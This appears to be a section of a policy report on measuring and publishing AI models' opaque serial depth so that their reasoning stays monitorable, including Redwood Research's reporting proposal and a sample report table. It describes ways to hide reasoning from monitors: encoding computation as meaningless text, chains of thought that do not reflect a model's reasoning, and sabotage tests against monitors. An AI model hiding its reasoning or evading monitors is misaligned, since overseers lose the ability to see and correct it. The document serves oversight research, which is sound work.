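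Training figures published together can reveal a model's size. The earlier run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP used 625,000 updates of 16 million tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in total. Dividing the FLOP by six times the number of tokens gives the model's size, 100 billion active parameters. If the developer published the FLOP and the number of updates but not the batch size, outsiders would learn the length of the serial chain but not the size of the model, because the same two figures would also fit a model half as large trained with batches twice as big.

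An auditor could see the exact values while the public gets rounded ones. Designers of cryptographic audits aim for stricter secrecy. Song lists the number of layers and the width among the things a proof must not disclose. FlashProve-Next doesn't fully achieve this yet, because its proofs for conventional models still reveal the models' rough dimensions.

### How developers could game a single target

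Each of these figures would become less reliable if developers were rewarded for improving it. If customers or regulators judged models by tokens on the critical path, a developer could halve the tokens and double the loops per token. The number of serial operations would stay about the same, but half as much of the reasoning would be in readable text. Rewarding parallel work encourages the spurious parallelism that Moonshot warned about.

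Sheffield and colleagues describe a design that someone might build to make a model look shallow. After each step, it converts the model's internal numbers into a long block of text, then converts the text back into numbers for the next step, so every step appears to begin and end with words. But the converter is trained only to preserve the numbers, so the words may mean nothing to a reader, and the system is effectively one long unreadable computation. The NLS rules count it as deep because its training turned words into a code for another kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues also considered requiring chains of thought to remain legible, but rejected this partly because companies might train models to write clean English that didn't reflect the models' reasoning.

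Companies could also game reports of total compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload in GPU-hours, which don't measure serial steps, and publish how much compute goes to research, customers and other uses. They concede that companies with a strong motive could evade their basic method, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

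Publishing several figures together makes them harder to game, because many tricks improve one figure but worsen another. Extra loops reduce the number of tokens but increase the depth, and useless threads increase total compute without changing the longest path.

Leaving out a pass mark also helps. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about models that reason in their internal numbers ("neuralese"), includes an argument that a required score would invite gaming and endless disputes about the test. A company that has just finished an expensive training run has a strong incentive to argue that its model passed. A commitment to publish results, with a third party checking the method, gives it less to argue about. That seems right, although an embarrassing figure can still hurt a company that has no threshold to meet.

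### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It calls for AI companies to report regularly on how far their designs could allow models to reason or communicate without readable text, and suggests opaque serial depth as the main measure. The proposal appeared on 10 September, a few days after OpenAI's statement about Astra. The blog post *What is neuralese?* notes that outsiders had no direct evidence for that statement.

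Under one proposed remedy, a company would publish its method for calculating depth, leaving out confidential details where necessary. It would apply the same method to open-weight models, whose designs anyone can inspect, and report its own models' depths as multiples of the open models' depths. If the company found a rearrangement that made its own model look shallower, it would have to apply it to the open models too.

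The report would cover all "near-frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including research prototypes the company never intends to release. Redwood Research wants the report to give the rough distribution of depths, and ideally also the largest depth among models in significant use and the depths of the models employees use most.

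A company might report, for example, that its most widely used model is 3.5 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B, that the deepest in regular use is four times as deep, and that one prototype is 40 times as deep. A report on released models alone would omit the prototype, which would be the clearest warning of a change in design. Abandoning such a design is also cheaper for the company at the prototype stage than after it has scaled the model up.

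Third parties would verify the report without needing to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false claims to the third party. Interviews could plausibly expose a company that reported a depth of 4 when the true figure was 40, since many engineers would know, but they would be unlikely to settle whether the figure was 3.4 or 3.6. That may be precise enough for Redwood Research's purpose, because the changes it worries about most would increase depth many times over.

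Depth doesn't fully capture communication between agents, so companies would also report whether their agents exchange internal numbers or store them in shared memories. Redwood Research suggests also, or instead, testing how well models perform without writing out any reasoning. If a new design improved those scores much more than overall ability, that would suggest more hidden reasoning.

### Intellectual property, burden and imperfect proxies

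Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would make companies share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest in knowing how they trade performance against monitoring justifies this. Rounded multiples and interviews keep the loss small for a conventional model. Outsiders most need the information when a design is unusual, but the company would also lose more in that case, since competitors who read about a prototype at 40 times the usual depth would learn that the approach looks promising.

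The calculation takes little work. Sheffield and colleagues believe that, given their paper and the details of a design, AI models already on sale can produce bounds close to the best possible. Keeping a list of every capable prototype, measuring how much people use each one and arranging interviews would take more effort. New kinds of model would also require some judgement about what counts as readable. Even so, this is far less than the record of every job on every chip that Dean and Larsen ask for.

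The objection about imperfect proxies is harder to answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth comes partly from trivial arithmetic, and Kimi-K3's comes partly from a type of layer that may matter less than its depth suggests. Sheffield and colleagues reply that these errors are small compared with the effect of switching to reasoning in internal numbers, which could multiply depth by a thousand. A company could also justify leaving out a trivial operation by disclosing only the number of FLOP and learned parameters that operation uses. Sheffield and colleagues hope a better measure will eventually weight each path by the amount of computation along it. Until then, exceptions are a possible loophole, so the third party would have to approve them.

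Depth is also only an indirect measure of whether a monitor would catch a model doing something harmful, which is what safety researchers want to know. A participant in the discussion about banning neuralese proposes that laboratories test this directly, and use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. Another participant objects that the result would arrive after the company had paid for the training, and that such tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for. The first replies that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence could take several generations of models to appear, and by then the company might depend on the design. Depth is the better early warning because a developer can calculate it before training begins, even if direct tests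 later provide stronger evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing verification too soon, because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. A depth multiple calculated by a published method would be a standardised claim that others could check, though it would describe only a model's design and not its safety.

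Some channels that companies could use for these reports already exist or are planned. The EU's code of practice provides for developers to report to the EU's AI Office on how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI has been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards". Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. These auditors could carry out the interviews if the companies give them access to the right engineers.

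### A sample report for systems A and B

The format below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assumes that the two systems use a standard transformer with 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and 100 billion active parameters. Each system consists of the model alone, without tools or people. The last column applies to a closed model that customers reach over the internet:

| Line | System A | System B | Can an outsider check it? |
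|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP | No |
| Total tokens | 64,000 | 64,000 | Only against the provider's bill |
| Tokens on the critical path | 64,000 | 1,000 | Partly, from the time taken |
| Depth per token, relative to Gemma 3 1B | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Parallel width | 1 chain | 64 chains | Partly, from the time taken |
| Time on 16 Nvidia H100s | 640 seconds | 10 seconds | The time, but not the hardware |

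Redwood Research's general formula gives depths of 7,120 for A and 6,640 for B at the longest text each system reaches, compared with 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B at its maximum length. Summing the depths of all passes on the critical path gives at most about 450 million serial operations for A and 6.6 million for B.

The times assume that each chain generates 100 tokens per second. Erdil's simple model gives a ceiling of about 175 tokens per second for a model of this size on 16 H100s, with 16-bit parameters and short texts. The assumed rate is 57 per cent of that ceiling, which is within the range that real services achieved in Erdil's comparison. A full report would also state how many other requests the chips were serving.

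A customer can infer part of B's structure by timing its response. Its 64,000 tokens arrive in 10 seconds, or 6,400 tokens per second. If no single chain can run faster than the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI advertised for Ultrafast mode, B must have run at least nine chains at once, and its critical path can't have been longer than 7,500 tokens. The customer could therefore reject a claim that B wrote one long chain.

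The same check reveals almost nothing about A, because its 64,000 tokens in 640 seconds could have come from one chain at 100 tokens per second or two parallel chains at 50 each. Someone would have to inspect the provider's logs to confirm that A generated a single chain. If the model were open-weight, anyone with 16 H100s could run both systems and check every line.
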